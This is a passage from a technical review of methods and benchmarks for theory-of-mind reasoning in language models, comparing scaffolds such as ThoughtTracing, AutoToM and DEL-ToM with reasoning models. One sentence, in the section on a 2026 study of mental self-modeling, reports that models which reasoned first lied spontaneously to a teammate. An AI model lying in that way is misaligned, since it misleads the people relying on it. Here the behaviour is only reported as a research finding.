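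| Where Karen thinks the chips are | Probability before | Chance that she opens the fridge first | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Microwave | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by 0.48 gives the last column, the probabilities for what Karen believed as she reached for the door. Once she sees that the fridge contains no chips, she no longer thinks they are there, whichever hypothesis was right.

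The same rule applies to goals. In the story that GPT-4o got wrong with PDDL-Mind, Karen found chips in a microwave and closed it again. Someone who wants chips rarely does that, so the hypothesis that she wants something else should gain weight.

Researchers used to specify the hypotheses and probabilities by hand, typically for small artificial worlds such as grids. The newer systems get both from a language model, so they can work on ordinary stories.

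### Four hypotheses in plain language

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, introduced ThoughtTracing, which follows one person through a text:

1. The model separates the person's actions from the surrounding events and notes what the person perceived at each step.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the person thinks, each with a weight of 1/4.
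3. At every later step, it updates each hypothesis to fit the new events.
4. If the person acted, the model rates how likely that action is under each hypothesis. It picks from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program turns these into weights that add up to 1.
5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones in proportion to the weights. This drops weak hypotheses and duplicates strong ones. If the four become too similar, the model paraphrases them.
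6. The model writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses for each step.

The program redraws when the effective sample size, usually defined as 1/Σw², falls below 2. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, so the program would redraw. The procedure is modelled on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique for tracking something hidden over time.

ThoughtTracing doesn't use the question while it traces. The base model then answers the question from the story with the summaries inserted, with or without chain of thought. Each cell below gives accuracy for chain of thought alone, ThoughtTracing alone, and both together. The FANToM figures are the share of conversations in which the model answered every question correctly.

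| Base model | Reworded ToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0 / 76.0 / 74.3% | 40.7 / 41.5 / 54.7% | 56.0 / 60.0 / 69.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.5 / 71.3 / 77.0% | 11.3 / 9.4 / 17.0% | 47.0 / 44.0 / 58.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 / 74.3 / 61.5% | 17.0 / 30.2 / 45.3% | 51.0 / 54.0 / 64.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.8 / 74.3 / 76.0% | 1.9 / 1.9 / 32.1% | 41.5 / 46.0 / 53.0% |

On ToMi, ThoughtTracing alone beat chain of thought by 6.5 to 16 points. On the other two benchmarks, most of the gain appeared only when the model also reasoned over the summaries. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did worse with ThoughtTracing, although Kim and colleagues write that the method improved every model on every benchmark. In their results, Llama scored 47% on MMToM-QA unaided and 44% with ThoughtTracing alone. On BigToM, it fell from 96.4% unaided to 77% with ThoughtTracing and chain of thought together.

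GPT-4o's average chain-of-thought score on MMToM-QA also looks wrong. The paper reports 82.3% on belief questions and 56.1% on goal questions, but gives an average of 56.0%, which is lower than both. If the two scores are right, the average is about 69%, and ThoughtTracing did not improve on chain of thought for GPT-4o on this benchmark.

The models were weak at inferring people's goals. When a person kept coming across an object without touching it, the models often hypothesised that the person was looking for that object, as GPT-4o did with Karen. Reweighting can't correct this mistake if the object is wrong in all four hypotheses, because the weights still add up to 1.

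### Choosing what to include in the model of the agent

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the full Bayesian calculation. For each question, it has to select which hidden variables are relevant, such as what the person observed, believes or wants, and how much of the story to include.

AutoToM starts with the last moment of the story and the few variables that the language model considers essential. The model proposes possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program discards unlikely values, multiplies the probabilities and sums over everything the question doesn't ask about. It then scores the result:

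U = −H − 0.02 · n, where H = −Σ p ln p

H, the entropy of the answer probabilities p, measures uncertainty, and n is the number of hidden variables. If U is below −0.693, AutoToM adds the variable that raises U most. If no variable helps enough, it includes an earlier moment of the story.

In one BigToM story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. With only her observation and belief as hidden variables, AutoToM gave a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. That means H = 0.693 and U = −0.733, so AutoToM went on to add her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. The probability rose to 97% and U to −0.195, and AutoToM gave the correct answer.

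The table compares AutoToM with SimToM, both using GPT-4o as the base model, and with GPT-4o alone. The February 2025 paper doesn't list chain of thought as a separate baseline.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | SimToM | AutoToM | AutoToM's model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 32 |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 77.5% | 86.9% | 14 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 75.5% | 31 |
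| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 47.6% | 81.4% | 35 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 36 |

AutoToM was most useful where the answer depended on interpreting behaviour. With AutoToM, GPT-4o's score on MuMA-ToM's belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 88.3%, but its score on questions about what one person believes about another's goal rose from 48.3% to 79%. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM answered three more of the 200 questions correctly than SimToM did.

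BigToM's backward questions, which require inferring a person's belief from their actions, test inverse planning most directly. AutoToM correctly answered 78.5% of the false-belief questions and 73% of the true-belief questions, compared with 62% and 63.5% for GPT-4o alone. However, when Kim and colleagues had 510 people re-annotate part of BigToM, average agreement was only 79% on the false-belief backward questions and 68% on the true-belief ones. Some of the benchmark's answers are therefore debatable, so the size of AutoToM's gain is uncertain.

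### Choosing among reasoning traces with a trained verifier

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) have a model reason through a story many times, and they train a second model to pick the best attempt. The training labels come from dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for how beliefs change in response to events.

The logic uses possible worlds, each a complete description of the facts. Sally believes that the ball is in the basket if it is there in every world she considers possible. Events can also look different to different people. When Anne moves the ball, Sally is away and assumes that nothing has happened. The logic combines each world w with each event e that can occur in it. From the pair (w, e), a person considers (v, f) possible under one condition:

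(w, e) R′ (v, f) exactly when w R v and e Q f

Here R links a world to the worlds the person considers possible, and Q does the same for events. After the move, the only world Sally considers possible is one where nothing happened and the ball is still in the basket. To find what Anne thinks Sally believes, one takes the worlds Anne considers possible and finds the worlds Sally considers possible from each. The logic can also represent Sally secretly watching through the window, because Anne's version of the event can leave out the watcher. TimeToM's belief solver would get this case wrong.

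Wu and colleagues used a simulator of this logic to label 20,000 synthetic stories with the correct belief after every action. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step belief traces for the stories and used the simulator's labels to identify the wrong steps. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples to score each step. The training took under three hours on one processor.

To answer a question, the base model writes N traces and the verifier scores every step. The program combines the step scores in each trace, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. It then adds up the scores of all traces that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The logic has no probabilities, so DEL-ToM weighs attempts at reasoning about a belief rather than the beliefs a person might hold.

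| Base model | Traces per question | Hi-ToM, one trace | Hi-ToM, chosen by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,024 | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 75.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Simple majority voting among the traces did not improve accuracy, so the gain depends on the verifier. The verifier's accuracy also matters. In a separate test, the original verifier judged 90% of steps correctly, while a smaller one based on Llama-3.2-3B judged 86.7% correctly. With the smaller verifier, Qwen3-4B scored 75% on Hi-ToM, no better than without a verifier.

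These scores may also be somewhat too high. With 1,024 traces, Wu and colleagues chose the best way of combining step scores for each question. If they used the correct answers to choose, nobody could do the same for a question whose answer is unknown. They also state in an earlier version of the paper that their own generator produced the Hi-ToM test data as well, so the verifier had trained on stories with the same rules.

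Michal Kosinski's handwritten stories are a better check. On these, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 84.4% to 89.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 84.8% to 88.8%. The gains are smaller than on Hi-ToM, but they suggest that the verifier had learned something beyond the generator's templates.

In Wu and colleagues' single-trace baseline, GPT-4o scored 87% on one-chapter Hi-ToM stories, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 50% for GPT-4o and 72.5% for AutoToM on stories of that length. The questions differed, and Wu and colleagues' prompt probably also explains part of the gap, since it has the model write out the belief after every action.

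### Beliefs that influence one another

ThoughtTracing and AutoToM mostly compare rival accounts of the same belief. But a person deciding whether to flee a wildfire holds several beliefs at once, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", and each can strengthen another. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (March 2026) treats K such beliefs as latent variables, quantities that the system never observes and has to infer. Each belief b_i is either present or absent, and a whole combination has the probability

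P(b_1, …, b_K) ∝ exp(Σ φ_i(b_i) + Σ φ_ij(b_i, b_j))

The term φ_i measures how well belief i fits the latest observation and the person's earlier beliefs, and φ_ij measures how well beliefs i and j fit together. With six beliefs, the system computes all 2⁶ = 64 combinations at each step.

A language model with fixed weights turns the text into vectors, and the system learns to convert those vectors into the φ terms. It learns this from recorded actions, without labels for what anyone believed. Training favours beliefs that make the recorded action likely and stay close to what the system would have predicted from the observations alone.

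With Qwen3-8B as its language model, the system correctly predicted 84% of intermediate actions and 92% of final evacuation decisions in survey data from people affected by wildfires in the United States. AutoToM reached 39% and 70%, but the system had an advantage because it was trained on such actions. For most of the six beliefs, the system's inferences also matched people's own ratings better than the other methods' did.

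The next table gives accuracy on belief questions and then on action questions for two of the models tested on the standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Belief graph | AutoToM | SimToM | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, Llama-3-70B | 85.7 / 93.3% | 97.9 / 84.7% | 98.0 / 93.0% | 96.8 / 75.6% |
| SimpleToM, Qwen3-32B | 94.8 / 99.1% | 90.6 / 74.6% | 98.0 / 95.0% | 94.7 / 76.7% |
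| BigToM, Llama-3-70B | 96.6 / 87.0% | 97.8 / 87.0% | 53.0 / 54.0% | 81.2 / 88.0% |
| BigToM, Qwen3-32B | 87.5 / 89.0% | 90.0 / 87.0% | 35.5 / 74.0% | 90.0 / 87.0% |
| OpenToM, Llama-3-70B | 94.5 / 89.5% | 80.0 / 82.0% | 86.0 / 62.0% | 86.0 / 91.0% |
| OpenToM, Qwen3-32B | 91.0 / 88.5% | 74.0 / 85.0% | 82.0 / 83.0% | 81.0 / 91.0% |

The belief graph had the highest action score in 11 of the paper's 15 combinations of model and benchmark, tied for the highest in one, and had the highest belief score in eight. Its advantage was clearest for actions on SimpleToM, but SimToM came within about four points of it with these two models and needs no training. On BigToM and OpenToM, direct answers often predicted actions just as well. These benchmarks involve only one or two beliefs and a single step, so the graph has little to represent. SimToM's 35.5% on BigToM is well below chance, which suggests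 a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

### What the extra computation buys

ThoughtTracing and AutoToM require no training, so they are scaffolds in the strict sense. DEL-ToM and the belief graph are not pure prompting. DEL-ToM leaves the base model unchanged but needs a trained verifier, and the belief graph has to learn from examples of people's actions.

AutoToM has the most detailed compute figures. Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with variants that use less or more compute, averaging the results over their five benchmarks.

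| Version of AutoToM | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last moment of the story only | 68.7% | 17 | 7,200 |
| No variables added | 76.9% | 27 | 11,000 |
| Full method | 80.9% | 30 | 11,300 |
| Unlikely hypotheses kept | 80.2% | 48 | 17,300 |
| Every moment of the story | 78.0% | 50 | 21,600 |

On MMToM-QA, the full method, which chooses what to include, took 31 calls per question. Considering every moment took 117 calls and raised accuracy by only one point.

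Simpler scaffolds still compete well with AutoToM. SimToM, which makes two model calls, nearly equalled it on Hi-ToM. PDDL-Mind, which makes three, scored 88.3% on MMToM-QA with GPT-4o, compared with 75.5% for AutoToM, though the two teams used different samples.

Kim and colleagues report output length instead of the number of calls. If ThoughtTracing extends and rates each hypothesis in a separate call, a step with an action takes about ten calls, including one for perception and one for the summary. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing and chain of thought wrote less than half as much text as the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its medium setting. This count excludes the input, which the model must reread at each call. OpenAI's o1 scored 76.5% on the same questions without a scaffold, higher than every ThoughtTracing result.

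The belief graph needs two prompts per belief at each step, or 12 for the six wildfire beliefs, but the model produces only vectors, not text.

DEL-ToM's cost depends on the number of traces. A thousand traces from a small model take a lot of computation for one question, but the best scores came from GPT-4o-mini with only four. At the paper's prices of $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini and $10 for GPT-4o, four GPT-4o-mini traces would cost about a quarter as much as one GPT-4o trace of the same length, excluding the verifier.

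### Are the likelihoods good enough?

The Bayesian calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. In the example about Karen, the fridge hypothesis was 75% probable when the likelihood of her opening the fridge was 0.9 if she thinks the chips are there and 0.2 if she doesn't. If a model supplied 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the prior times the likelihood would be 0.24 for both hypotheses, making them equally probable.

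ThoughtTracing's weights improve accuracy only modestly. When Kim and colleagues gave all hypotheses equal weight throughout, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average across three models and three benchmarks. Removing the step that infers what the person perceived lowered accuracy by about 12 points, so most of ThoughtTracing's benefit comes from the kind of inference that PercepToM already made explicit. On MMToM-QA, however, removing the weights lowered accuracy by 5 points on average and removing the perception step lowered it by 3, which makes sense because the benchmark's questions depend heavily on interpreting actions.

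ThoughtTracing's weights are best understood as a rough ranking of hypotheses rather than strictly Bayesian probabilities. The model sees the person's latest action when it updates a hypothesis and then rates how well the hypothesis explains that same action, so the action counts twice. Full sequential Monte Carlo corrects for this, but Kim and colleagues left the correction out because most commercial models don't give access to the necessary probabilities. In their formula, a weight also depends only on the latest action and not on the previous weight. They found that having the model choose from six verbal ratings worked better than computing probabilities from its output.

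AutoToM's results also cast doubt on the language model's probability estimates. When AutoToM used every moment of the story, its accuracy fell by 3 points on average and by 8 on BigToM. Extra evidence should not make Bayesian inference worse on average if the probabilities are accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting information, which means that the model's likelihoods change with details that should make no difference. They also acknowledge that the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

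AutoToM's stopping rule makes this worse because it depends on how certain an answer is, regardless of whether it is right. The threshold of −0.693 is the score for a 50/50 split between two options, with no penalty for hidden variables. With two options and three hidden variables, AutoToM accepts an answer once its probability reaches about 67%. If a model overestimates a likelihood, a wrong answer can reach that probability and end the search before AutoToM processes the evidence against it.

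Rough likelihoods may be enough for multiple-choice questions, where only the order of the answers matters. An assistant deciding whether to warn its user needs accurate probabilities, because a 55% chance that the user is mistaken may call for a different response than a 95% chance. Testing the probabilities would mean checking whether beliefs given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured answer accuracy instead, so their results support using these methods to choose an answer but not relying on the probabilities.

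## Reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

The methods described so far compensate for a base model's weakness at filtering a story, recording events or comparing hypotheses. Reasoning models may do much of this unaided, because their training leads them to write a long chain of thought before answering. If this reasoning is enough to track who believes what, scaffolds will help these models little.

### What the training rewards

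The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works through a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks its final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running the code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers.

Longer reasoning could help models track beliefs too. To work out where Sally will look, a model has to go through the events in order, note who was present at each and catch its own mistakes, and the same habits are useful in a proof. Gong, Li and colleagues doubt this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, but there are few such checks for questions about minds, so longer reasoning may lead it away from a correct first answer.

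The training may also teach less than it seems to. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, draw on a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that reasoning models mostly become more reliable at problems they could already solve in some attempts before that training. Directly rewarding correct answers to belief questions has had mixed results. According to Gong and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained this way could do worse than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

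### Claude with thinking on and off

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model. They ran Claude with reasoning on and off because it was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely. They took most of their tests from a 2023 study that compared language models with children aged 7 to 10. These included first-order and second-order Sally-Anne stories; the Strange Stories, which ask why a character said something untrue or sarcastic; and the Imposing Memory test, which asks true-or-false questions about a story's facts and its characters' nested mental states.

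An answer earned full marks if the answer and its reasoning were both correct. It earned half marks if the reasoning was nearly correct, or if the model changed its answer when asked to explain it.

Most of these tests were too easy to separate the models. Every model got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones. Claude averaged about 95% on the Strange Stories with thinking on or off. On the Imposing Memory test, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

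Ullman's altered stories had been public since 2023, so newer models might have seen them in training. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories, each with two questions, using the same kinds of change. The table gives the average for each story.

| Story | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A see-through shoe box has the wrong label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
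| A driver cannot read the road sign | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| A friend has told Jake what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| A flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A flower moves from on a chest to on a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A phone call announces the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
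| All 14 questions | 71% | 50% | 68% | 64% | 64% |

Thinking raised Claude's score by 21 points. The whole difference comes from six questions on which Claude got half marks without thinking and full marks with it. In one, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself.

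De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning that they find the right line of thought more reliably, but does not give them a new way of reasoning about minds. The half marks fit this conclusion, since Claude could often reach the right answer with thinking off but needed a second try. However, there were only fourteen questions, and one of them, which asks which way the driver will turn, has no clear answer because a driver who cannot read the sign could turn either way.

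Nearly every model failed the two flower stories. Adu is away when the flower moves, but he would see it on entering the room, so the expected answers are the aquarium and the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people picture the scene, whereas a model has to work out from the words what Adu can see. Models did better on the story with the see-through shoe box, which states that the contents are visible. This agrees with Pi and colleagues' earlier explanation of why models fail on transparent containers. However, both flower stories end by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which makes the old location seem like the right answer. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the suitcase story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

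De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Claude with thinking off has still been through the training, so comparing the two settings does not isolate what the training added. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero only where a model allowed it, and sent only some models a follow-up prompt asking them to explain their answers.

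### More false beliefs, fewer true ones

De Haan and colleagues reused figures for older models that Kim and colleagues published with ThoughtTracing in 2025, because running full benchmarks would have cost too much. The table shows accuracy on reworded ToMi stories.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
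| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, so its average did not change. It seems to have become more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, regardless of what the character had seen. De Haan and colleagues point out that o1's true-belief score, by contrast, rose with effort. At high effort, o1 still answered fewer than half of the true-belief questions correctly.

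On FANToM, o1-preview answered every question correctly for 44.4% of conversations, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues see this as further evidence of robustness, because one wrong answer fails the whole conversation. But o3-mini never scored above 1.9% on the same measure, and DeepSeek-R1 scored below GPT-4o on MMToM-QA (49.0% against 56.5%). These figures support a gain in belief tracking for some reasoning models, mainly the larger ones.

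### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four others on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. The two Qwen3 models allow the closest comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7% | 82.2 → 79.2% | 79.7 → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7% | 82.2 → 81.7% | 79.7 → 81.8% |
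| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9% | 78.2 → 74.9% | 76.3 → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1% | 70.5 → 64.8% | 67.4 → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0% | 73.2 → 71.4% | 75.4 → 77.5% |

Reasoning was associated with higher scores in all five pairs on ToMBench and lower scores in all five on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, it was associated with higher scores in two pairs and lower scores in three. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly on Hi-ToM's deeper questions, falling from 76.2% accuracy on first-order beliefs to 19.6% on fourth-order ones, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed between 60% and 65%.

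Qwen3-32B often succeeded on different questions with and without reasoning. It answered 58 of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for each question would have given a score of 61%, compared with 45% for reasoning alone. No one has built a system that does this, but the overlap between the modes' correct answers is small enough that the idea is worth pursuing.

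### Why longer answers were worse

On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at a length of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and its correct ones were much shorter. Harder questions may require more reasoning, so length alone does not show that reasoning does harm. Gong and colleagues therefore varied the amount of reasoning directly. Raising o3's effort setting from lowest to highest reduced its Hi-ToM score from 83.8% to 69.3%. Stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning off. On ToMATO and ToMBench, o3's effort setting made little difference.

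In Gong and colleagues' results, long reasoning hurt performance most on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has the least ambiguous questions of the three benchmarks, since each answer follows from a list of movements and the rules about who saw them. This fits poorly with their explanation that extended reasoning about minds amplifies noise because the questions are ambiguous.

The limit on output length may be part of the explanation. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens for every model that supported a cap. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap falls at about 8,000 characters, close to where DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster. Some of those errors may be responses cut off before the model finished. Stopping the reasoning early and asking for an answer would then help simply because the model can answer before reaching the cap. Counting the responses that reached the cap would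 show how large this effect is.

### What the answer options do

Each Hi-ToM question comes with 15 answer options. When Gong and colleagues removed the options and asked the models to name the container, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

The gains from removing the options are surprising because options normally make a question easier by allowing a lucky guess. Gong and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models looked for reasons to support one candidate or another when they saw options, but followed the story step by step when they didn't. The list is also distracting, since in one of the paper's examples 12 of the 15 options name containers that never appear in the story. Considering these would lengthen the reasoning, so length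 may again explain part of the effect.

### Slow-to-Fast and Think-to-Match

Gong and colleagues designed two remedies that intervene while the model reasons. Both require control over each token, so the researchers tested them only on open models.

Slow-to-Fast counts how often the model writes "wait", which usually introduces another round of checking or a change of approach. When the model is about to write it for the third time, the program replaces the word with an instruction to answer at once. The table shows accuracy before and after applying this method. The last three models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

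| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7% | 64.8 → 70.0% | 72.9 → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2% | 71.4 → 72.4% | 77.5 → 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7% | 49.0 → 50.5% | 55.9 → 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1% | 70.6 → 70.8% | 77.3 → 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1% | 58.6 → 57.8% | 65.5 → 62.6% |

Most of the benefit was on Hi-ToM, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 13 points. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% on Hi-ToM with reasoning off, so for that model the method only made up for the harm that reasoning had done. The fixed limit of 1,500 tokens raised its score to 70.6%, so counting "wait" is not a very good way to decide when to stop. However, the best limit differed between models and benchmarks.

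Think-to-Match keeps the limit on "wait" but also has the model reason before it sees the options. The program then inserts the options, and the model picks the one that fits its conclusion. Gong and colleagues report a significant improvement on Hi-ToM but none on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open. One ToMBench question asks why a girl smiles at her friend while they watch other children play. Without the options, the model explained the smile as a signal to go to the park, which was not one of the four options. Hiding the options therefore suits questions with one definite answer, such as where an object is.

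### Reconciling the two studies

DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies. It was close to perfect on the psychological battery but got barely half of Hi-ToM right, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap between the studies' results. The tasks differ a great deal. Most of de Haan and colleagues' stories are short and need only one or two layers of belief. Their models mostly completed a sentence or answered yes or no, while Hi-ToM questions have 15 containers to choose from. De Haan and colleagues' grader could also give credit for reasoning that came close, whereas Gong and colleagues counted only correct answers.

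The two studies' results agree more closely on simple beliefs. In Gong and colleagues' detailed results, the reasoning model did at least as well as its non-reasoning counterpart in 14 of 15 comparisons on first-order belief questions across the three benchmarks. This count follows the paper in treating ToMBench's belief questions as first-order. On those questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6% to 83.3%. Reasoning models did worse mainly on questions about more deeply nested beliefs and other mental states, such as intentions in ToMATO's conversations.

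*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) also found a clear benefit from reasoning. It tested beliefs in 28 models released since May 2024 through their actions, such as asking a teammate what is in a container, telling the teammate what is in it, or passing. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason first, in a built-in reasoning phase or an ordinary chain of thought. Reasoning helped models most when they had to withhold information, for example because the teammate already knew it. Only models that reasoned first lied spontaneously.

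### Scaffolds on newer models

Reasoning models sometimes perform the steps of earlier scaffolds without being prompted to. Claude's summaries list the facts of a story and then what each character believes, much like SimToM's first prompt. In the suitcase story, Claude also wrote that Adu did not know about the move.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) turns statements like that into a prompt that asks the model to write down what a character knows and does not know, then think step by step with the full story still in context. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 91.5% on FANToM's false-belief questions, compared with 79.6% using SimToM and 76.8% using chain of thought. The main results all come from GPT-4o and older models without reasoning training, which may benefit most from the prompt.

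Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested scaffolds on much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026. Their own method, RecToM, handles nested beliefs by building one view inside another. To find where Anne thinks Sally will look, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model turns each sentence into a fact or an event, and a program keeps a list of the facts that hold after each one.
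2. The model marks which states and events Anne could observe. Where she missed something, her view carries over her last known facts.
3. The model builds Sally's view in the same way, but from Anne's view instead of the full story.
4. The model answers a plain question about the ball from the last state in that view.

The table shows overall accuracy, first on Hi-ToM and then on FANToM.

| Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | TimeToM | RecToM |
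|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 / 88.0% | 89.8 / 93.2% | 90.3 / 92.3% | 100 / 97.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.3 / 83.0% | 91.3 / 85.5% | 87.8 / 82.1% | 98.5 / 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 / 81.5% | 90.8 / 86.1% | 85.3 / 86.1% | 100 / 89.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0 / 68.8% | 83.8 / 75.3% | 70.3 / 77.8% | 99.5 / 86.1% |

RecToM beat chain of thought in every comparison, by 6 to 24 points. The older scaffolds were less dependable, and TimeToM lowered the Hi-ToM scores of three of the four models. RecToM's perfect scores should be interpreted with some caution, because the method is given rules about who can observe what in Hi-ToM. Those rules count people as observers of a move only if they are in the room, so Sally at the window would again not count. On FANToM, where such rules are harder to apply, the models sometimes treated a person who heard only the end of a conversation as having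 heard all of it.

When Lei and colleagues had newer models update the facts themselves instead of running PDDL-Mind's program, no score fell by more than 1.5 points, and GPT-5.4's did not fall at all. With GPT-4o, running the program had added up to 11 points. Removing the written facts and keeping only a list of observed events lowered the newer models' Hi-ToM scores by 4 to 11 points. Newer models seem able to do the program's work, but they still benefit from writing down the state of the world.

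These results do not show whether RecToM would help a model that reasons at length. With chain of thought, GPT-5.4 used only about 600 tokens per Hi-ToM question and Gemini-3-Flash about 1,100, so neither reasoned much. With RecToM, they used 6,600 and 9,400. Nobody has yet compared RecToM with free reasoning on these models at the same number of tokens. The tests of PDDL-Mind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 leave a similar gap. Yi and colleagues observe that stronger models leave less room for improvement on the easier question types.

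Liem's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Thinking Deliberately or Thinking Too Much*, comes closer to a direct test. It gave models a tool that extracts a character's beliefs, desires and intentions, and tested them on 50 FANToM conversations. Even without the tool, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 15 times as much as Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that its built-in reasoning was on. The tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on open belief questions from 47.3% to 72.7%, and on listing everyone who knows a piece of information from 39.4% to 57.6%. Its score on multiple-choice belief questions went from 89.1% to 90.9%, probably a difference of a single question. The share of conversations in which it answered every question correctly, excluding the open ones, stayed at 12.1%, while total token use tripled.

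## Recognising a belief and using it, 2024 to 2026

A model can correctly state what someone believes (recognition) but fail to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does (application). Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *SimpleToM* and found that strong models were nearly perfect at recognition but much worse at application.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

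In one SimpleToM story, the chips inside a can of Pringles have gone mouldy. Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf and heads for the checkout. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? The correct answer is no.
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay.
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, because she had no way of knowing about the mould.

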